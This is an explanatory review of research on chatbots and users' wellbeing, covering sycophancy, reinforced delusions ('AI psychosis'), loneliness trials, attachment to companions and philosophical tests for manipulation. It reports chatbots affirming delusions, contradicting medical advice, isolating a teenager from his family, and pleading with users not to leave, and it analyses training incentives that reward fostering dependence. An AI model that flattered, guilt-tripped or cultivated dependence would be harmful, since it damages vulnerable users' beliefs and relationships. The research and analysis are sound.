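About 1 conversation in 1,200 showed strong attachment to Claude. Among users with moderate or severe attachment, the most common role for Claude was substitute therapist. In conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or actions, signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values were more common when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

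Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The category includes made-up information, and one person in a spiral of distorted beliefs may have hundreds of conversations, so the figure doesn't count delusions or people. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Other companies' chatbots may do better or worse than Claude.

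The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. Williams and colleagues had shown with simulated users that training on ratings can reward harmful replies. The ratings from real users don't show whether the same people would have liked a more careful reply less.

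Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave below-average ratings. A company that asked for ratings a week later might therefore learn something it would miss by asking immediately. But users who had adopted a false belief continued to give above-average ratings, and most expressed no regret. Even delayed ratings would not reveal these cases, because the users didn't think anything had gone wrong.

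Sharma and colleagues then tested one of the preference models that developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite distortion. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training with such a model probably wouldn't create the problem, but it wouldn't remove it either.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic with each generation, but argues that reducing sycophancy further won't be enough, because users often ask for the verdicts and scripts that harm them.

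### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

News reports often call the extreme cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is broader than delusion and can include hallucinations and disordered thought. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The studies of chat logs counted messages that expressed wildly implausible beliefs, which isn't the same as diagnosing the person who wrote them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, says that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

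Clinicians disagree about what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. One view is that chatbots can cause the illness, so some of these people would have stayed well. Another is that chatbots trigger or worsen episodes in people already at risk. The most sceptical view is that the illness would have come anyway and the chatbot only supplied the subject of the delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them. Later patients have had delusions about radio and television, and clinicians have not concluded that broadcasting made them ill.

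The comparison with radio is incomplete because, unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the particular delusion, adds details and can argue against the people who doubt it. A better argument for the sceptics is that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, as Mehta and colleagues point out. A chatbot that had disagreed politely might have made little difference to someone who was already ill.

Case reports can show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but they rarely establish what started it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but his diagnosis was drug-induced manic psychosis.

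Aquilina (2026) reports in *Digital Echo Chambers* on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages closely match her grandiose beliefs. But she also had a slight fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can all accompany physical illness, so the match can't show that the chatbot made her ill.

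The cases that best support a causal role for chatbots are those of people with no earlier psychosis. Moore and colleagues cite one that Joseph Pierre and three co-authors published in 2025 as "You're Not Crazy". Even these cases could be coincidental, because so many people use chatbots that some first episodes will begin during heavy use by chance.

In a larger study, researchers in Denmark searched the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of chatbots (Fortune, 2026). According to PsyPost, the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common possible harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

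That is about one in 1,400 patients with possible harm of any kind and one in 5,000 with worsened delusions. Both figures are probably too low, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. But the notes can't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and the search covered only people already in psychiatric care, so it doesn't measure how often healthy users become ill. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about possible harm increased over time. This could reflect more harm, more use or more clinicians asking.

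Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He later told Aarhus University that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning is reasonable even if chatbots never cause psychosis by themselves, because the risk of worsening an existing illness is enough to justify it.

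Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with the model's sycophancy and tendency to make things up. They call this account provisional, but it fits the evidence better than either extreme. The *Science* experiments show that agreement can shift the judgement of ordinary people, the chat logs show chatbots sustaining delusions over long stretches, and the case reports often include some other source of risk. This evidence doesn't show how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

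Studies that follow large groups of people over time would provide better evidence. If chatbots cause or trigger many episodes, first episodes of psychosis should become more common where heavy use spreads, and less common among users of models that have become less sycophantic. If chatbots only shape the content of delusions that would have occurred anyway, the number of episodes should stay the same while more patients talk about awakened machines.

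Clinicians can ask patients whether they use a chatbot and what it has been telling them. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose their use but not what they discussed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A doctor who sees only the latest exchange may therefore miss how much the person has changed.

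## Effects on loneliness, well-being and human relationships

Most people who talk to a chatbot for company never develop extraordinary beliefs. They are more likely to notice that they feel less lonely, or that they see less of their friends. Studies of these effects have measured different things, so their findings can all be true even where they seem to conflict. A conversation with an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness, daily conversations over several weeks usually have little effect on average, and people who use chatbots mainly for company report lower well-being than other users.

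### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, compared a conversation with an AI companion to several other activities. Loneliness fell more after the conversation than after watching YouTube videos, writing in a journal, using an AI assistant built for tasks, or doing nothing. It fell about as much as after talking to a human stranger, according to De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

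The results supported the team's expectation that feeling heard would matter more than the chatbot's performance, which includes replying promptly, keeping track of the conversation and knowing the subject. Someone who types that her day was awful seems to get more comfort from a reply that engages with what she said than from one that is fast or knowledgeable.

These experiments are good evidence that the conversation itself caused the relief, but the relief was short. People who used a companion every day for a week felt better after each session, but the benefit did not build up across sessions. A stranger is also a low standard of comparison, since few lonely people would confide in one if they could call a friend.

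### Trials lasting weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, led a trial to test whether an AI companion makes people less lonely in general. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes how her team divided nearly 300 first-semester students into groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with a companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. All the students completed the same loneliness questionnaire at the start and end. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

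De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can also introduce someone to other people. This is arguably part of the value of human company, so it is more an explanation of the result than a flaw in the trial. The finding doesn't conflict with De Freitas's own, because he measured how people felt just after a conversation, whereas Li's team asked about loneliness in general.

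Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial of 183 people found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with others between those who chatted with a companion and those who played word games. With about 90 people in each group, though, a trial has less than an even chance of detecting an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. This could mean that companions change some users' social lives but not others'. It could also mean that people who see a chatbot as more human are more likely to credit it with changes in their lives.

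*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of a much larger trial, run with OpenAI, which also provided the data on preferences that Shi and colleagues analysed. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. After four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

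People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the trial randomised only the voice and the topic and let participants decide how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. A man whose partner has just moved out may well talk to a chatbot for longer and feel lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

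In this trial, participants who discussed personal matters reported a stronger preference for confiding in an AI. Shi and colleagues found the same shift among those who could talk about anything, whose preference for AI rose by 9.5% and whose preference for humans fell by 5.4%. Yet the conditions made no significant difference to how much people socialised. Participants may not have acted on their new preferences, or four weeks may have been too short for their habits to change.

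Results from other trials are mixed. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in emotional or social health between users of warm and cold chatbots. In the French experiment that Osmonbekov describes, personal conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier than having no chatbot. But in a six-week trial by De Freitas and other researchers, students given a companion designed for student wellness were less lonely than those without it, had better general well-being and felt more connected to their university. Because people who receive nothing know they are missing out, this kind of comparison tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is. Still, the result suggests that a companion built to improve well-being may do so.

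### How people judge their friends afterwards

A chatbot could also make someone's social life less satisfying without reducing how much they socialize. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Every other day, participants discussed a personal topic, such as a relationship or a career decision, with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

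By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with others as the neutral group did. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people they knew than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 40% of the difference in satisfaction.

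In a separate experiment, the researchers had 592 people discuss a problem with one of these chatbots and then imagine taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. For example, if a chatbot spends twenty minutes telling a woman that her anger at her mother makes sense, she might not call her sister that evening. If she does call, her sister may seem unkind for asking what she said to their mother.

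The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the team had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The comparison was also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people were less satisfied than they would have been without AI. But it points to a possible harm that wouldn't show up in a count of hours spent with friends. Users may still prefer the sycophantic style. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

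### Taking chatbots away

As more people use AI, it becomes harder to recruit first-time users for trials. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

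Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day without it did. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Their mood and broader well-being didn't change, and they worked about as much as before. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

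About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations, so this trial did not test companionship. Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that everyday tasks used to bring people together. Without a chatbot, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. But only 8% of the two-week group described turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

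Several features of the trial could have affected its small result. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who managed two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for one day. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers also enrolled only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone deeply attached to a chatbot.

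The trial weakens the idea that only emotional conversations affect people's relationships. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent on it. If the explanation about everyday tasks is right, even a chatbot with no warmth could make its users slightly lonelier.

### People who use Character.AI for company

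Trials mostly recruit people who will talk to whatever chatbot they are given. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied people who had chosen a companion themselves. They surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, asking six questions about well-being that covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. They also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of the participants donated.

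Only 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Emotional support came up in 80% of the donated sessions and romantic role-play in 68%. People who choose "entertainment" on a survey may therefore also be using a chatbot for company.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users, on a scale where typical scores were between 4 and 5. Well-being was also lower among people who described their chatbot as a companion, and among those whose donated chats showed more companionship. Intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, but not in the donated chats.

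To see how these two results fit together, the researchers let the effect of intensity differ between companionship users and everyone else. Leaving out age and other background factors, their model was

well-being = constant + 0.30*I* − 0.40*C* − 0.31*IC*

where *I* is how far someone's intensity of use is from the average, in standardised units, and *C* is 1 for people who mainly want companionship and 0 for the rest. For other users, each unit of intensity went with a well-being score 0.30 higher. For companionship users it went with a change of 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which is practically nothing.

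Intensive companionship users reported no lower well-being than light ones. The gap between companionship users and other users was wider among intensive users because the others reported unusually high well-being. The usual summary, that the link between companionship and low well-being is stronger among intensive users, is therefore correct but misleading. However, each unit of self-disclosure among companionship users was associated with well-being 0.30 points lower, so those who confided most did report the lowest well-being. Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship in other ways.

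According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the "intensity" score is based not only on how long people spend chatting but also on whether they are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Happy people may be more inclined to say that they are proud of a hobby. The supplement also shows that people who donated their chats had lower well-being and disclosed more than those who did not. Its text says that donors used chatbots more intensively, but its table indicates that they used them less intensively.

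### Why the survey cannot show direction

Zhang and colleagues asked about chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, so the results can't show why the two are linked. Companionship use might lower well-being, unhappy people might be more likely to look for companionship, or something else, such as a bereavement or a long illness, might cause both. The survey did find that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which fits the second explanation well but doesn't rule out the first.

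The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, but much of the coverage suggested that they had. El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) translates as "AI chatbots that promise to fight loneliness can end up making it worse." ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) and the university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), give the same impression. Chatbots may have this effect, but the survey is not evidence that loneliness worsened, because it measured each person only once. Loneliness was also just one of the six questions behind the well-being score.

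Stanford HAI also reports that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the published regression, however, more intensive use was linked to higher well-being overall, and the link was stronger for people with fewer close ties (about 0.36 points per unit of intensity for someone with a small network, compared with 0.14 for someone with a large one). People with small networks did have lower well-being on average, and companionship use did not narrow that gap.

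### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people again can help show whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after about a year. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more later, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being. But use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the second survey.

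The paper concludes that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being because it replaces time with other people. But the main associations behind this conclusion all come from the second survey, which measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. The figures would look the same if people who had lost touch with friends during the year turned to Character.AI as a result. More than 60% of the original participants also did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the platform that the researchers used for recruitment.

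Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

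Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use seems slightly stronger because it comes from a broad questionnaire, which is a more stable measure than a single question. A single question can capture a passing mood that the questionnaire smooths out, but its answers contain more random error. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

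Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined social media data with users' own accounts. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us" and stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

### Teenagers

The trials above studied adults, including some students in their first months at university, and the results may not apply to younger people. De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to social signals develops faster than their impulse control. They are also still learning how to make friends and settle quarrels, so spending time with a chatbot instead of other people could be worse for them than for adults.

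Much of what researchers know about teenagers and AI companions concerns how they use them. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. According to De Freitas's summary, 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person, and 31% found such conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. But 18% used companions to practise social interactions, which might help a shy teenager talk to people.

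The survey covered a single point in time, so it has the same limits as the first study of Character.AI users. A teenager who takes a serious problem to a chatbot may have stopped confiding in a friend, or may never have had anyone to tell. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over several years and see whether friendships declined before or after chatbot use increased. The year-long studies by Zhang's and Folk's teams followed only adults.

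Individual cases show how a chatbot can come between a teenager and his family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In testimony to the US Senate, quoted by Shi and colleagues, his family said the chatbot had told him that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see". It then said that it had seen everything and was still his friend. A single case can't show how often this happens or what would have happened otherwise. But a reply like this gives a teenager a reason to confide in the chatbot instead of a brother, and time-use surveys would not detect it.

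### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People can also suffer when a companion disappears. In 2023, Replika's maker removed its erotic role-play feature, and many users said their companion was no longer the same. De Freitas and three colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after that change, and from before and after OpenAI's 2025 switch to GPT-5, which replaced the model many ChatGPT users had grown used to.

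Both changes led to angry posts. The Replika posts showed more signs of loss, including greater sadness, language associated with poor mental health, and statements that the companion's personality was completely gone. After both changes, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who had written about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

To test whether this was grief or disappointment with a product, the researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. But they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it than at losing a favourite app, brand or car. They also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. When asked a similar question, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below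 every human relationship.

People often predict their own feelings badly, so the mourning they expect may differ from what they would actually feel. People who post on Reddit about an update are also likely to be the ones who mind it most. Still, the two kinds of evidence are consistent, and the contrast with ChatGPT suggests that the kind of relationship matters more than the disruption of losing a familiar tool.

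OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. Some users loved the model, but it also wrote most of the messages that Moore and colleagues could match to a model in their logs of delusional spirals. Retiring such a model may protect some users but leave others grieving. A company could at least announce the date well ahead, let people save their conversations and avoid changing a companion's personality overnight. These steps would not remove the loss, but they would give users time to prepare.

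### Attachment or addiction

De Freitas explains such reactions with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and the people who care for them. He argues that people's relationships with AI companions have all four of its usual signs:

- staying close, as when Replika users keep the app open while they work
- distress at separation, as after the 2023 update
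- turning to the companion for comfort, which the short experiments on loneliness support
- drawing enough security from it to explore and act independently

The fourth sign has the weakest evidence, as De Freitas acknowledges, but it matters most for users' welfare because a good attachment helps a person go out and do other things. Someone who stays close to a companion, misses it and seeks comfort from it could be either thriving or dependent.

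As evidence that companions comfort users, De Freitas also cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked about it directly, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports deserve serious attention, particularly since 90% of the students were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. But the survey had no comparison group, and students whom the app had failed to help may have stopped using it.

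The newest part of the account concerns caregiving, a separate urge to protect someone who seems distressed. A companion that says "Don't abandon me" appeals to this urge, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that seems to need them. De Freitas suggests this could displace human relationships, as users give a chatbot the care they would otherwise give to people. He thinks older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after.

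His own farewell experiments offer little support for the caregiving account so far, because guilt did not explain why people kept typing. But the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and he predicts that pleas will work better on people with a stronger attachment. He also predicts that feelings of responsibility will help to explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after allowing for the comfort they get from the companion. Both predictions can be tested. Evidence that pleas work equally well on new and devoted users would count against the account.

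Other researchers describe heavy use as addiction. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions with companions. They looked for six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, using companions to change one's mood, escalating use, distress when stopping, damage to other parts of life, and failed attempts to quit. Companions that acted as romantic partners were often associated with changing one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Damage to relationships and personal goals was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%).

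That last finding is a reason not to assume that only romantic companions cause trouble. But Agarwal and colleagues inferred these signs from what people chose to post and did not diagnose anyone. Some of the signs also describe ordinary enthusiasm or love. A person with a new partner thinks about them constantly, feels better in their company, wants to see more of them and is miserable when they leave. Damage to the rest of a person's life and repeated failure to stop are better evidence of a disorder. The people in Shen and colleagues' Reddit study who kept deleting and reinstalling an app may well have had one.

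There is little evidence that typical users are addicted. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Attachment fits the evidence on grief better, and it allows for relationships that benefit people. Time limits might help with compulsion, but an attached user who feels responsible for a companion may need its maker to stop it from pleading.

### Why the results conflict

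| Study | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One conversation, or a week of daily use | Other activities, or a human stranger | Brief relief, about equal to a stranger |
| Li's trial | Two weeks | A daily journal sentence, or texting a student | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No overall effect |
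| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant differences |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Slightly less lonely without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | A year | No separate group | More use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |

An invented example shows how one person could produce most of these results. A woman rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 every morning. Each evening she talks to a companion and her rating falls to 45, but by the next morning it is back at 60. Researchers who run an experiment and question her straight after a chat will find a drop of 15 points. If they run a trial and question her in the morning, before and after a fortnight of chats, they will find no change, because the companion hasn't cured her loneliness. If they survey people like her and compare them with people who don't use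 companions, who average 35, they will find that companion users are 25 points lonelier, even though the companion didn't cause her loneliness.

A chatbot's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. It looks helpful compared with spending the evening alone, but less so compared with talking to a fellow student. The fair comparison is with what the user would otherwise have done, which differs between a widower who sees nobody and a teenager with friends nearby. If the widower gains as much as the teenager loses, the average effect could be close to zero even though the chatbot affected both.

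Studies also recruit different people. The Character.AI surveys only accepted users who had been on the site for more than a month and had used at least three chatbots, which excluded anyone who tried one and gave up. Trials of new users include people who would otherwise give up, but pay them to continue.

The amount of use varies even more. Participants in several trials talked to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* suggests that the Character.AI users surveyed averaged roughly half an hour a day, and some spent far longer. Researchers can't easily assign volunteers to hours of daily companionship for a year, and they would have ethical reasons not to. They could instead pay a randomly chosen half of companion users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. That would test directly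 whether heavy use keeps people lonely. The evidence on grief suggests that some participants would find the break painful, so researchers would have to let them return to their companion at any time, and the most attached users might never sign up.

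## When emotional influence counts as manipulation

Whether a companion harms a user is a separate question from whether it manipulates her. A companion may keep a woman up until two in the morning by making her feel guilty about logging off, yet leave her no lonelier than before. It may also make her lonelier without manipulating her, as a long television series might. Telling these cases apart requires a test for manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, which classify some of the most ordinary things companions do differently.

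### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions and contrasts it with persuasion and coercion, which are open. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives to weigh. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the person knows why she gave in. A manipulated person does not fully understand why she acted. On this account, an influence is manipulative if its target is unaware of it and could not easily notice it, and if someone intended it to stay hidden.

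Two stories about martinis show how the test works. In the first, friends tempt someone who shouldn't drink by showing her fine martinis, and she has one. She can see what they are doing, so the decision, though poor, is her own. In the second, different friends want to keep her sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. She doesn't drink, and she never learns why the articles appeared. Susser and colleagues count only the second story as manipulation, even though it led to the better decision.

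Sometimes people can see the influence but not its purpose. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. Suppose they later learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead. Susser and colleagues argue that the smokers would rightly feel manipulated, even though they had seen the pictures.

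The guilt trip is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. They argue that it amounts to coercion if the target can't resist it, and that a target who can resist but gives in has acted on a bad reason.

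That answer leaves too little room between the two. The encyclopedia quotes a discussion of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but he agrees despite his doubts because refusing would be awkward. He did act on a bad reason, but that description leaves out the pressure the doctor put on him.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

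Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that one person can operate in another. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

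This test works well for guilt trips. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he isn't deceiving her. He is using her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should on her turn.

Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle's account to explain. Suppose a man tells a friend that he will drop her unless she does as he wishes, and he means it. Her belief is true, and her fear of losing him fits the situation. None of the levers has clearly moved away from its ideal, yet most people would call this manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Noggle has since proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which he also counts as a mistake. That fits someone who gives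 in to nagging and regrets it, but a person might also sensibly decide that keeping the friendship is worth doing what the friend wants.

The sober drinker presents the opposite problem. Her friends moved her beliefs and desires towards their ideals, so by Noggle's test they did nothing manipulative.

### Bypassed judgement and exploited weakness

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Read literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, but it misses guilt trips, whose targets do think about what to do. Broadening the idea to any influence other than rational argument makes it cover far too much, including the encyclopedia's examples of graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing up for a date.

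A more promising test is whether an influence exploits a weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), also by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. With an AI companion, the relevant weaknesses might be a user's loneliness, grief or fear of abandonment.

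Using a person's weakness to influence them can be harmless or kind. A nurse who gets a frightened child talking about dinosaurs during an injection relies on how easily the child is distracted, and few parents would object. One could call this justified manipulation, but then calling something manipulation would no longer imply that anything is wrong with it, and we would need a further test to distinguish the nurse from a salesman who uses the same trick.

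### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

All of these tests originally described what people do to each other. Susser and colleagues require someone who intends the influence to stay hidden, and Noggle requires an attempt to lead another person astray. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so and some deniability, although the incentive can come from another person or system. If training on ratings has taught a chatbot to encourage its most dependent users to drink, and nobody at the company planned this, there may be no intention of the kind these tests require.

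One could conclude that such a chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone, but the encyclopedia points out that small children often behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some definitions require. It also cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. In the remaining answers, whether the chatbot manipulates depends on the designer's attitude, the purpose of the system's behaviour, or what happens to the user.

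Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, suits the first approach. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they pick whatever method works without caring whether it gives the other person a reason to act. A company can be negligent about a model in this way without planning to deceive anyone. OpenAI may have been negligent when it released the flattering GPT-4o update after some testers had felt that its behaviour was off. The drawback of looking at designers is that a careful company and a careless one might release companions that send the same guilt-laden message, and the company's care would not make the user who receives it any better off.

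Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look mainly at the system. They begin with incentives, which they find by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training. For a companion that earns a reward whenever a user comes back the next day, part of the diagram would be

reply → user's attachment → return visit → reward

The system has an incentive to influence a user's attachment because its replies affect that attachment, which in turn affects its reward. The incentive also depends on the length of time over which training adds up rewards. A system rewarded for one reply at a time may learn to flatter, but it gains nothing from slowly making someone dependent.

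An incentive to manipulate is neither enough to establish manipulation nor necessary for it. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a model without one can still copy manipulative lines from its training text. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a notion of intent that makes no claim about consciousness or blame. In this sense, a system intends an effect if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. One proposed check is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the system adapts.

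To help find out why a companion pleads with users who say goodbye, researchers could give it users who leave sooner whenever it pleads. If it switches to cheerful farewells, the pleading probably served to keep people there. If it keeps pleading, it may be imitating romantic fiction. Nobody seems to have run this test on a commercial companion. The tailored advice Williams and colleagues got from their model is not enough to show planning, because the model could have learned a different habit for each type of user.

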